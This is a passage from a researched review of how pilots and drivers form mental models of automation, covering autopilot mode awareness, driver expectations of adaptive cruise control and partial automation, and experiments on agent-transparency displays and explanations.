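Mumaw wanted to know whether pilots miss these changes because they scan the instruments badly or because they don't know what to expect. With Sarter, Christopher Wickens and colleagues at NASA, he had twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles and recorded where they looked. The pilots had to handle a change of runway, new altitude limits and instructions that took them off their planned route. Three times, the researchers displayed a false mode label to see whether the pilots would notice. Afterwards, they tested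 how well the pilots understood the system.

In its main results, published in 2007, the team reported that pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode labels. Pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made by itself. At other times they looked at a new label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

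Eye tracking can show that a pilot did not look at a label, but it cannot show that a pilot understood one. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, add that people can be aware of information they have not looked at directly. For instance, a pilot might hear the engines change or remember what the other pilot said.

Pilots can also fail to check a mode label because they don't know when the mode is likely to change. They have dozens of things to look at, and a pilot who doesn't expect a change has no particular reason to check the label at that moment. For this reason, Mumaw describes good monitoring as driven by knowledge. Teaching pilots when the labels are likely to change would probably help more than telling them to look at the labels more often.

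Poor knowledge of modes does not explain every lapse, however. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), twelve pilots flew approaches in a simulator, and during one approach an experimenter secretly triggered the wrong descent mode. The aircraft began to descend much too fast, but ten pilots did not notice until they were well below the intended path. All of them presumably knew that a high rate of descent near the ground was dangerous, and they needed no special knowledge of the autopilot to recognise one.

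### Is poor feedback the real cause?

Donald Norman, the psychologist who studied people's mental models of calculators, thought the main fault lay in the machine. In *The "problem" of automation*, Norman (1990) argued that the trouble was too little feedback from the automation, rather than too much automation. If an engine gradually loses power and the aircraft starts to pull to one side, a human copilot would probably mention having to turn the wheel further and further. An autopilot can make the same corrections silently until it reaches its limit, leaving the captain unaware of the problem until then.

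Norman described automation as having an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over work from people, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either more intelligent or less.

In the information formula's terms, Norman blames unseen context, whereas a lack of knowledge would count as mistaken understanding. If Norman is right, pilots should predict what will happen next well when someone tells them what the aircraft is doing, but badly when they have to find that out from the display.

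Some of Sarter and Woods's results fit this prediction. Late in their simulated flight, they switched off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to realise the beam was off, although they were looking straight at the display. The MD-88 captain who climbed through 5,000 feet had faced a similar design, in which a label went blank. In the 737 survey, 25 reports came from pilots who could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, which a better display could have drawn.

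But poor feedback at the time cannot explain the results of the take-off question or of Mauro and colleagues' study. Pilots answering the take-off question knew the relevant facts, that the aircraft was moving at 40 knots and the autothrottle was on, but 13 of the 20 still did not understand what the autothrottle would do. Mauro and colleagues' pilots read a description of the events, so they had no display to misread.

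Sarter and Woods argue that displays that give poor feedback stop pilots from learning, because pilots who never see what the system is doing cannot find out that their mental model of it is wrong. This would help explain why thousands of hours of flying made so little difference to Mauro and colleagues' results, but Javaux's account of how pilots forget rarely used rules predicts the same thing.

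*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combines the two diagnoses, concluding that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate command, the pilot's mental model has a gap, and feedback is weak. It also reports that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the movement of the aircraft, not from the displays. This arguably supports Norman's view, since a display that pilots consult only after the aircraft has flown past its target altitude does little to help them predict what the automation will do.

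Studies of the Airbus A320 partly tested whether more capable automation would solve the problem. For *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) collected accounts of surprises from A320 pilots and then observed pilots in a full-mission simulator, which recreates a complete flight. They found that mode errors and surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft, and that pilots had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. They suggest that this may be because the A320's automation acted more independently and its parts affected one another more. Norman might reply that designers had given the aircraft more power to act without making it much better at keeping pilots informed.

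The evidence supports Norman's view of what designers should fix more than his view of what pilots lack. Both problems are real, and how much a pilot must know depends partly on how explicit the display is. During take-off, the 737 shows the label "N1", which is useful only to a pilot who knows what the autothrottle does in that mode. A message such as "throttles will advance unless autothrottle is off" would give the pilot the rule as well as the mode. Conversely, Mauro argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that the knowledge pilots gain from training is only a framework, which they must fill with current information.

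A direct test would compare how well pilots predict the aircraft's next action when they have a better display, better training, both or neither. None of these studies made that comparison, so their results don't show what share of surprises each remedy would prevent.

### How often pilots are surprised

Simulator studies cannot show how often surprises happen in service. Sarter and Woods filled one hour with rare events that a pilot might not meet in years, because they wanted to expose gaps in knowledge. In their study, 16 of 20 pilots mishandled a question about abandoning a take-off, but this is not an estimate of how often such take-offs go wrong. The pilots also had no real colleague to catch a mistake, since the second pilot was an instructor helping to run the experiment.

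Pilots in a simulator also expect trouble. In a survey reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, 60 per cent of pilots said they had had difficulties when abandoning a landing, most often with capturing the new altitude or managing the automation. Only half of those pilots said they had also had difficulties with the manoeuvre in the simulator, perhaps because they were ready for it there. According to a speaker at a conference that the Foundation covered, training simulators also usually present automation as either working or switched off, without the slight failures that are harder to recognise.

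Surveys give a rough idea of how often automation surprises airline pilots. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports on a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, who experienced an estimated three surprises a year each. The typical pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is about one surprise in every 110 flights. In 90 per cent of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. A separate survey of 145 pilots by Joris Field, described on the aviation website Avi-Go, found about two episodes of mode confusion a year.

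If Boeing's figure is even roughly right, pilots miss far more mode changes than this. An ordinary flight includes many mode changes, so a pilot who missed a third of them would miss at least one on most flights. Nearly all of these misses must be harmless, presumably because the aircraft still does what the pilot expected, as it did at first for Rushby's imaginary pilot.

The Dutch pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 per cent of cases and their own lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in only 19 per cent. *Models of Automation Surprise* treats the reports of malfunction as signs of misunderstanding, because aircraft systems are so reliable. This is plausible, and the pilots' mistake would be similar to that of the volunteer who thought Kieras and Bovair's panel was behaving at random. But the survey did not check what had happened on each flight, so some of the pilots may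 have been right.

The estimated rate also leaves out wrong predictions that pilots never discovered. A pilot might wrongly believe that the autothrottle will stay off after an abandoned take-off, and never find out because they never have to abandon one below 64 knots. That pilot would have no surprise to report in a survey.

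## Studies of drivers using partly automated cars

Drivers can use a car's automated speed and steering control on the day they buy it, without reading the manual, whereas airline pilots train for years before they supervise an autopilot with passengers on board. Studies of drivers therefore show what people learn about automation from a description, a product name or ordinary use, and whether this is enough to predict what the car will do.

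Most of these studies concern two kinds of equipment. Adaptive cruise control holds the driver's chosen speed and slows the car to keep a set gap when its sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead. Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise, adds steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, because the car may not warn them when it reaches its limits. For example, it may fail to detect a motorcycle at the edge of the lane, lose track of the vehicle ahead on a bend, or drive straight at an object lying in the road.

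### What drivers believe their cars can do

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested how much drivers infer from a system's name. It gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five partial automation systems without describing what the systems did. According to FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019), 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", and 6 per cent thought they could safely take a nap.

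Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Do I have it?* that many drivers misjudge what automation their own car has, although owners have more information than the car's name. A driver who has only cruise control but believes the car also keeps itself in lane will expect it to steer round the next bend.

Even among regular users, many treat partial automation as more capable than it is. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 200 users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist for the IIHS. All three groups said they were more likely to do things like eating or texting with the system on than when driving unassisted. According to the institute's announcement, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53 per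 cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

These answers measure how comfortable drivers feel, which is different from how well they can predict the system. A person might know exactly when Super Cruise fails and still feel comfortable because failures are rare on the roads they use. Super Cruise also allows hands-free driving on approved roads, which may make its users feel more at ease. The survey shows that many drivers are willing to stop watching, but it doesn't show in which situations they would predict the system's behavior wrongly.

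### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published an experiment in 2013 that tested how long a wrong description of a system affects a driver. Fifty-one people drove a simulator along the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times in six weeks, all using the same adaptive cruise control. Beforehand, 17 of them read a correct description of it, 17 read one that left out its problems, and 17 read one that added problems which never occurred. Beggiato also reports the experiment in his doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation* (2014).

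By the end, the other two groups described the system much as the correctly informed group did. People given the idealised description had learned about the problems by running into them, while those given the overcautious description had gradually stopped describing problems they never encountered.

While driving, participants also did a visual search task on a screen. Drivers who expect trouble should pause such a task, so the researchers could use the pace of work to infer what participants anticipated without asking them. Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task as a difficult situation approached, even on the first drive. Those who had read the idealised description did so only after experiencing one system failure in that kind of situation.

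| Description | Expected the real problems on the first drive? | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Rose steadily |
| Real problems left out | No, only after meeting them | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Imaginary problems added | Already less alert to the imaginary ones by the second drive | Started lower, then rose steadily |

Using the system corrected the drivers' mental models, but those who had read nothing about its real problems learned of each one only by experiencing a failure. In a simulator, such a failure somewhat reduces trust in the system. On a real motorway, the first failure could cause a collision, so a driver who gets an accurate description beforehand has a large advantage, even if all drivers have the same understanding a month later.

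### How long learning takes

In a second study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). The participants read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on real roads ten times over two months. They learned most on the first drive and less on each later one. Their learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, when they had driven a total of about 185 kilometres in three and a half hours.

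That figure is encouraging, but it only measures how long people took to learn what they could from driving one route. The manual had also described limits that they never encountered on the road, and these tended to fade from their mental models. Forgetting an imaginary problem had made drivers' beliefs more accurate in the simulator, but drivers on the road forgot true warnings in the same way, because people who have never seen either come true can't tell from experience whether a warning is false or describes a rare event. Javaux had described pilots losing rarely used rules over years of flying, whereas these drivers began to lose theirs within two months.

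Beggiato recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of limits they have not encountered. Another option is to let drivers experience the rare cases somewhere safe. *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2026), a fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American motoring association's research charity, describes a study that varied the number and type of edge cases (situations beyond the system's capability) that drivers encountered. *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* (Goldin, 2023) reports that drivers' understanding improved with use, and that those who met rare edge cases as well as routine events understood the system better.

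Most owners don't get reminders or rehearsals. The AAA Foundation's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) tracked how new owners' understanding of adaptive cruise control changed over their first six months. In announcing the results, AAA (2022) contrasted people who learn by practice alone with adequately trained drivers, who it said could use the technology effectively.

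### Whether better knowledge makes drivers quicker

A driver can do well on a questionnaire about cruise control and still react late. In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) tested how much knowledge affects driving by comparing 39 people who understood adaptive cruise control well with 39 who did not. They chose people who had scored high or low on four screening questions, then widened the gap by teaching the low scorers only how to work the controls and the high scorers also how the system behaved and where it failed.

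A longer test confirmed the difference, especially on questions about the system's limits. The strong group averaged 92 per cent on those questions and the weak group 47 per cent, which is not much better than guessing on a test of mostly true-or-false items. The weak group averaged 79 per cent on questions about what the system does when it is working. Yet 92 per cent of the weak group felt the session had improved their knowledge of the system's functions and limitations, compared with 95 per cent of the strong group.

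Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes in a simulator. In three of the edge cases, the cruise control did not respond to something ahead:

- The car in front changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle.
- The car in front changed lanes and revealed roadworks.
- The car in front drifted towards the hard shoulder, and the system stopped detecting it.

Drivers who understood the system better generally did better, but the differences were modest. Among people who switched the cruise control off, those in the strong group did so sooner, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also kept a greater distance from the hazard (p = 0.04). There were only eight collisions, five in the weak group and three in the strong one. Higher test scores went with shorter response times, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.36 in the three events, so knowledge accounted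 for roughly a tenth of the variation in response time.

Whether drivers switched the system off depended heavily on the type of hazard. Nearly everyone in both groups did so for the roadworks, which nobody hit, but only half to three-quarters did so in the other two events. Roadworks look like a place to take over, regardless of what a driver knows about radar. A motorcycle looks like ordinary traffic, which cruise control is supposed to handle, and the strong group was more likely to switch the system off for it.

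In a fourth event, the system detected a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour and began to slow down for it. Only 9 people in the strong group left the system on, compared with 16 in the weak group. Gaspar and colleagues point out that neither response was clearly safer. Learning about failures may have made people take over even when the car would have handled the situation, a mistake that usually does little harm.

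The experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from training. Eighteen people in the strong group had already driven a car with adaptive cruise control, compared with three in the weak group, and someone who has learned about such equipment may be a more careful driver in other ways. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomly assigning people to the two kinds of training.

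Knowing a system's limits also helps only with failures that have a recognisable cause. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures, then exposed them to both predictable and unpredictable ones, such as mechanical faults or software errors. Before the predictable failures, the drivers changed where they looked and were quicker to put their hands on the wheel and take over. This shows that people can act on visible cues to a failure, but because all 16 drivers were trained, the comparison doesn't show how well untrained drivers would have done.

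### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

When a driver using automation hits something, it can be hard to tell whether the driver didn't see it or saw it and expected the car to avoid it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, designed a series of experiments to distinguish these two cases. They recruited 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automated driving and put them behind the wheel of a Volvo, one at a time, on a test track near Gothenburg.

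The car steered itself and followed another car along a rural road for half an hour, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, almost without fault. Then the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car, which left the driver about three seconds to react. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object from a bend in the road, more than ten seconds before reaching it.

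The first 30 drivers were told only to supervise the car. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group, and only one driver began steering before it braked.

For the other 76 drivers, the car would not brake, and the researchers tried to keep them attentive. Messages appeared if they looked away too long. Sixteen read a two-page manual explaining the car's limits and their duty to intervene. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days earlier. The training explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and how to respond to one. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

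| Preparation | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, with reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training, with reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training, with reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The differences between the groups are not significant. Some drivers crashed despite being instructed, but the experiment can't show whether instruction prevented other crashes, because every driver who had to avoid the obstacle had received some instruction.

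Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drivers further in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. On a seven-point scale of trust in the car to handle the situation, those who crashed averaged 6.2 and those who did not averaged 3.8. One driver explained that the car had been braking for the vehicle in front all along, and that this was a direct obstacle too. That was a reasonable inference from half an hour's experience, but it contradicted what the drivers had been told in training.

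In Endsley's terms, these drivers could perceive the obstacle and understand that it was in their path, but they projected the wrong response from their car. This error was dangerous because it left them less time to react. They were travelling at 70 kilometres an hour, and the obstacle was about 60 metres away when the other car swerved, so a driver who waited one second to see whether their own car would brake lost about a third of that distance. The car also gave no sign that it had not detected the obstacle, a kind of silence Norman objected to in autopilots.

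Pipkorn and colleagues found further evidence that noticing and acting are separate steps. They used video to record when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers showed surprise earlier at the dummy car than at the smaller rubbish bag, but they did not steer earlier. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel throughout the drive did not change how soon they responded.

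A later simulator experiment supports the same conclusion. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving under daytime and after dark lighting conditions* compared manual driving with hands-off partial automation. It found no consistent difference in how soon drivers first looked at hazards, but with the automation on they acted later and came closer to a collision.

The Volvo study separates attention from prediction less cleanly than its headline figure suggests, because people who trust a car watch it less. Among the 60 trained drivers, about 38 per cent of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash. About 15 of the 76 drivers, or 20 per cent, watched the road throughout those five seconds and still crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the half-hour before the obstacle, in which 70 per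 cent of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road.

Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle before the other car swerved, although it had been in view and their eyes were on the road. Victor and colleagues accept that looking without seeing might explain some crashes, but think it more likely that the drivers saw the obstacle and predicted wrongly.

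The drivers gave their reasons and rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just sat still while a car hit a rubbish bag may conclude that they must have trusted the car. Some remarked that this was a controlled test and the crash would probably not have been dangerous. They were right, since a safety driver was sitting in the back, but the share of drivers who would crash on a public road could be quite different. The finding that instruction and watching the road are not enough to make every driver intervene seems better supported, because it needs only a few clear cases and the study has more than a dozen.

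### Owners on ordinary roads

Mica Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and kept a record of the experience. Her 2017 paper described mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, difficulty building a mental model of the system, and susceptibility to distraction. The automation made situation awareness more variable rather than uniformly lower. An attentive driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more, while an inattentive one may take in less than when steering.

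One person's diary can't show how common such problems are, and Endsley was looking for them. But few people know more than she does about supervising automation, so the gaps in her mental model probably didn't come from carelessness or a lack of general expertise.

Endsley (2018) argues in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* that the more reliable and robust automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. The same presentation lists how far test vehicles in California drove between disengagements, when a person took over or the system gave up control. In 2017 the figure was 4.5 miles for Mercedes-Benz and 5,596 miles for Google's Waymo. Someone driving 11,000 miles a year would see about 2,400 disengagements at the first rate and two at the second. The first driver would have far more chances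 to learn where the car fails and more reason to keep watching.

Evidence from other owners is more reassuring. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" test software, and found that one reason people switch the automation off is that they anticipate a failure. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded 323,384 miles in Teslas, about a third of them on Autopilot. According to *MIT Study*, on the technology site Slashdot, they identified 8,682 tricky situations. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 per cent of these and responded in time in another 4.5 per cent. The researchers found no slow responses or missed hazards.

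That seems to conflict with the test-track study, in which more than a quarter of drivers crashed. The way the MIT team found its cases partly explains the difference. The team started from moments when a driver took over from Autopilot, so it probably would not have counted a problem that the driver never reacted to. The MIT drivers had also chosen when to use Autopilot and had experienced its faults for longer than half an hour.

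Drivers can act early without accurately predicting what the car will do. A driver who switches Autopilot off before every set of roadworks will look well prepared in the data, even with no idea whether the car would have managed. This may be the best policy for most people, because judging whether the road ahead looks unusual is easier than predicting what the car will do. It works less well when the hazard is a motorcycle in light traffic, because the scene looks ordinary.

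### What each method can show

The methods answer different questions, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

| Method | What it shows best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | What large numbers of people say they believe or feel comfortable doing | Whether they would predict the car correctly in a particular situation |
| Diary | How surprises arise over months of real use | How common they are, and any mistakes the diarist never noticed |
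| Simulator | How people with different knowledge respond to the same rare event | Real danger, and failures that the researchers did not think to program |
| Test track | How people respond to a real obstacle in a real car | Repeated events, traffic, and the habits of a long-term owner |
| Recordings of owners' cars | What people do on roads they chose themselves | What they expected, and enough rare failures to study |

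*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) notes that many studies of cruise control had used people who had never driven with it. Researchers can easily give different groups of these novices different descriptions of the system, as Beggiato and Krems did, but studying novices can't show how years of ownership affect a driver's mental model.

Researchers in these studies almost never asked drivers, just before an event, what the car was about to do. Gaspar and colleagues came closest, with three drawings of traffic situations in their written test. Beggiato's search task measured whether people expected trouble, but not what kind. In the other studies, researchers inferred what the driver had predicted from a late response or from what the driver said later.

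The cruise control in Beggiato and Krems's simulator was identical on all three drives. Manufacturers can now change a car's software overnight, and an update can change when the errors a driver has learned to expect occur, as it can with any learned system. The owner might then have to repeat three and a half hours of practice, and may not know that anything has changed.

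## Experiments on displays that show what a system will do next

A car owner would have less to relearn after an overnight software update if the dashboard showed what the car was about to do. Such a display might also have helped the drivers on Volvo's test track who wrongly expected the car to brake. A light showing that the car was not braking could have corrected them when it mattered, if they had looked at it.

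Displaying the system's state is not always enough. In the earlier example, a glare indicator didn't help an operator who didn't know how glare affected the vehicle. If the display instead read "may not stop in glare", the operator would learn both that glare was present and that it might keep the vehicle from stopping. In principle, a display could replace some of the knowledge that operators now have to learn beforehand.

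### Three levels of transparency

Much of the research on such displays uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. An agent here is a robot or program that chooses its own actions. The model's three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, cover what the agent is doing, why it is doing it, and what it forecasts.

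One of their examples is the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that travels with soldiers on foot. The table combines features from several versions of its display.

| Level | Question | What the robot's display can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Its position, current goal, and the state of its battery and communications |
| 2 | Why? | The main reason for its choice, such as saving time, and hazards such as rough ground that could overheat it |
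| 3 | What does it forecast? | The resources it will use, when it will arrive, and how certain its information is |

An operator will find the robot's next move mainly at level 1, which includes proposed actions. Level 3 covers the expected results of those actions, so the two levels roughly match Holland Michel's distinction between actions and effects.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all of their three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust. If a display shows that a robot is unreliable, people should trust the robot less.

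### Whether a displayed forecast improves prediction

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, gave each of 45 students one of three displays for a simulation of this robot. The first showed the current condition of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second added zones on the map that would help or hinder the robot. The third also showed how certain the information about each zone was, and the expected condition of the robot's resources at the end of the route.

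The students answered eight questions, 18 times each, as the robot moved. The table gives the average scores on four of them.

| Question | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| When did the robot's status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| What type of hazard did it last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
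| Why did its resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The first group's low scores on the last two questions can't be compared fairly with the other groups' scores, because the first group's display didn't show hazards. Boyce and colleagues found no significant difference between the second and third groups. But none of the eight questions required a forecast, so the experiment could not show whether the third display helped people make one. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*, likewise found that more information about a robot did not improve situation awareness, although it helped people judge how far to trust the robot.

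*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a later experiment in which Selkowitz and other colleagues did ask participants about a robot's future state. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four versions of its display. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display included forecasts of its resource use and arrival time than when it showed only its status, or its status and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their predictions further. Workload was about the same with all four displays.

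This is fairly direct evidence that a display can improve prediction, but the participants may have just read the forecast and repeated it. A forward simulation test would have made them work out the prediction themselves. The difference may not matter to operators while the display is working, but when it is wrong or unavailable, they have to rely on what they have already learned.

A display can also show the system's limits and let the operator judge whether a plan stays within them. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed fuel display in which a grid of blocks represents a full tank, with a different colour for each part of the plan. A red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel, and any planned use below that line turns red. The operator can see which part of the plan would take the vehicle too low, even after the plan changes. This is an example of ecological interface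 design, which makes the relationships that govern a system directly visible. Chen and colleagues report that several studies found such displays helped operators understand what agents were doing and predict what the agents would do next.

### Accepting and rejecting a system's plans

The best-known experiment on the three levels tested people's decisions rather than their predictions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had students direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. The students completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added forecasts and their uncertainty.

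The agent's recommendation was wrong on three of every eight missions because the agent did not account for outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted. Students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display, and it did not increase their response time or workload.

The agent's plan was already on the screen, so the students did not have to predict it. Their task was more like deciding whether to accept Marvin's verdicts on the assembly line. The workers there had to learn from experience where Marvin failed, whereas the students could compare each plan with the commander's message. If the agent's stated reason was to save fuel and the commander cared only about speed, a student could reject the plan without having seen the agent make that mistake before. A forecast of arrival times could then help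 the student choose between the two plans.

The third display added both forecasts and uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which of them helped. Kimberly Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a replication, later published as *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020). According to the 2018 article, people again performed best with the fullest display, which included uncertainty. Their workload did not rise, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. The researchers had also moved most of the extra information from the map to a separate area below it, which may have contributed to the delay.

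For urgent decisions, Chen and colleagues suggested a shorter display that shows the proposed action and its outcome but not the reasons. None of these experiments tested it, because they all added the levels in order.

### Where the wider evidence agrees

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) systematically reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to help. The results were most promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work, with situation awareness and performance improving without extra workload. Results varied with the task, the type of agent, and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

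The review's measures, situation awareness and performance, cover more than prediction. Projection is only one part of situation awareness, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that people are better at foreseeing what the system will do. Performance can improve because a display helps someone choose a better plan, as it did for Mercado's students.

Experiments have also produced mixed results on whether extra information slows people down or adds to their workload. In a study by Tove Helldin and colleagues, which the 2018 article cites, people classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and certain the sensors were, but they decided more slowly and had a higher workload. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system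 for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the situation when the display included the system's reasoning.

### When more explanation does not help

A single extra detail can cancel the benefit of an explanation. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) is about people who accept an agent's advice without checking it. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

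Seeing only RoboLeader's reason made people less complacent and better at choosing routes. When the display also showed the age of the report, they did about as badly as people who had seen no reason. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that the age was ambiguous. An hour-old report might mean that the fog had cleared, or the agent might already have allowed for that. To use the report's age, people needed to know how RoboLeader treated old reports, which the display didn't tell them.

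Those participants had information about their original route but not the alternative. In a second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the benefit of seeing a reason largely disappeared. The explanation seems to have helped mainly when people could not check the recommendation themselves.

More recent work has tried to shorten explanations by giving only the reason for doing one thing instead of another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, developed a way to generate these contrastive explanations for agents that choose actions using stored beliefs, goals and plans. In one example, an agent that fetches coffee can use a staff card to get free coffee from a kitchen, get better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there, or buy good but expensive coffee from a shop.

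Suppose the agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full explanation of why it took that card has six parts:

- Its goal was to get kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in the office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the contrastive explanation keeps only the second and fifth parts of the full explanation. The program finds these parts by searching a tree of the agent's goals and options and removing the reasons that don't distinguish the two actions. Winikoff tested this on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer.

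The short answer should help someone predict that the agent would take a colleague's card if its own were missing, but not what it might do if Ann came back. An operator therefore has to ask about the right alternative, which requires some idea of what else the system could have done.

Winikoff then ran an online experiment comparing full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation, and analysed the answers of 104 people. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who saw full ones. Neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who saw no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who saw the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none.

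The participants rated their own understanding but did not predict what either system would do next, so the experiment is evidence about how explanations affect people's confidence, not their ability to predict. Because both systems were trustworthy, it also doesn't show whether a contrastive explanation would help someone notice a mistake.

### Where the forecast comes from

A system calculates its forecast from its model of itself and its surroundings, so an error in that model can affect both what the system does and what its display shows. Suppose the test-track Volvo had displayed its plan for the next few seconds. If its sensors had missed the rubbish bag, the display would have correctly shown the car continuing straight but wrongly shown the lane as clear. A driver who saw the bag on the road but not on the screen could have taken this as a warning, but only if the driver knew that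 the car would not avoid an object missing from the screen.

Showing uncertainty only partly solves this problem, because the system usually estimates its uncertainty with the same model. Mercado's agent could not have allowed for a commander's preference that it had no information about. People also misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, although the odds increase from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest that designers consider ranges and graphics instead of single numbers, but acknowledge that researchers have not settled on the best way to show uncertainty.

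An operator can check a forecasting system without knowing how it works by comparing its earlier forecasts with what happened. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give designers fourteen rules, one of which is to show current data alongside past values, related information and expectations for the future, partly so that people can see how well projections match reality. For example, if a drone has arrived ten minutes later than forecast on each of its last five flights, its operator can correct the sixth forecast without knowing the cause of the delay.

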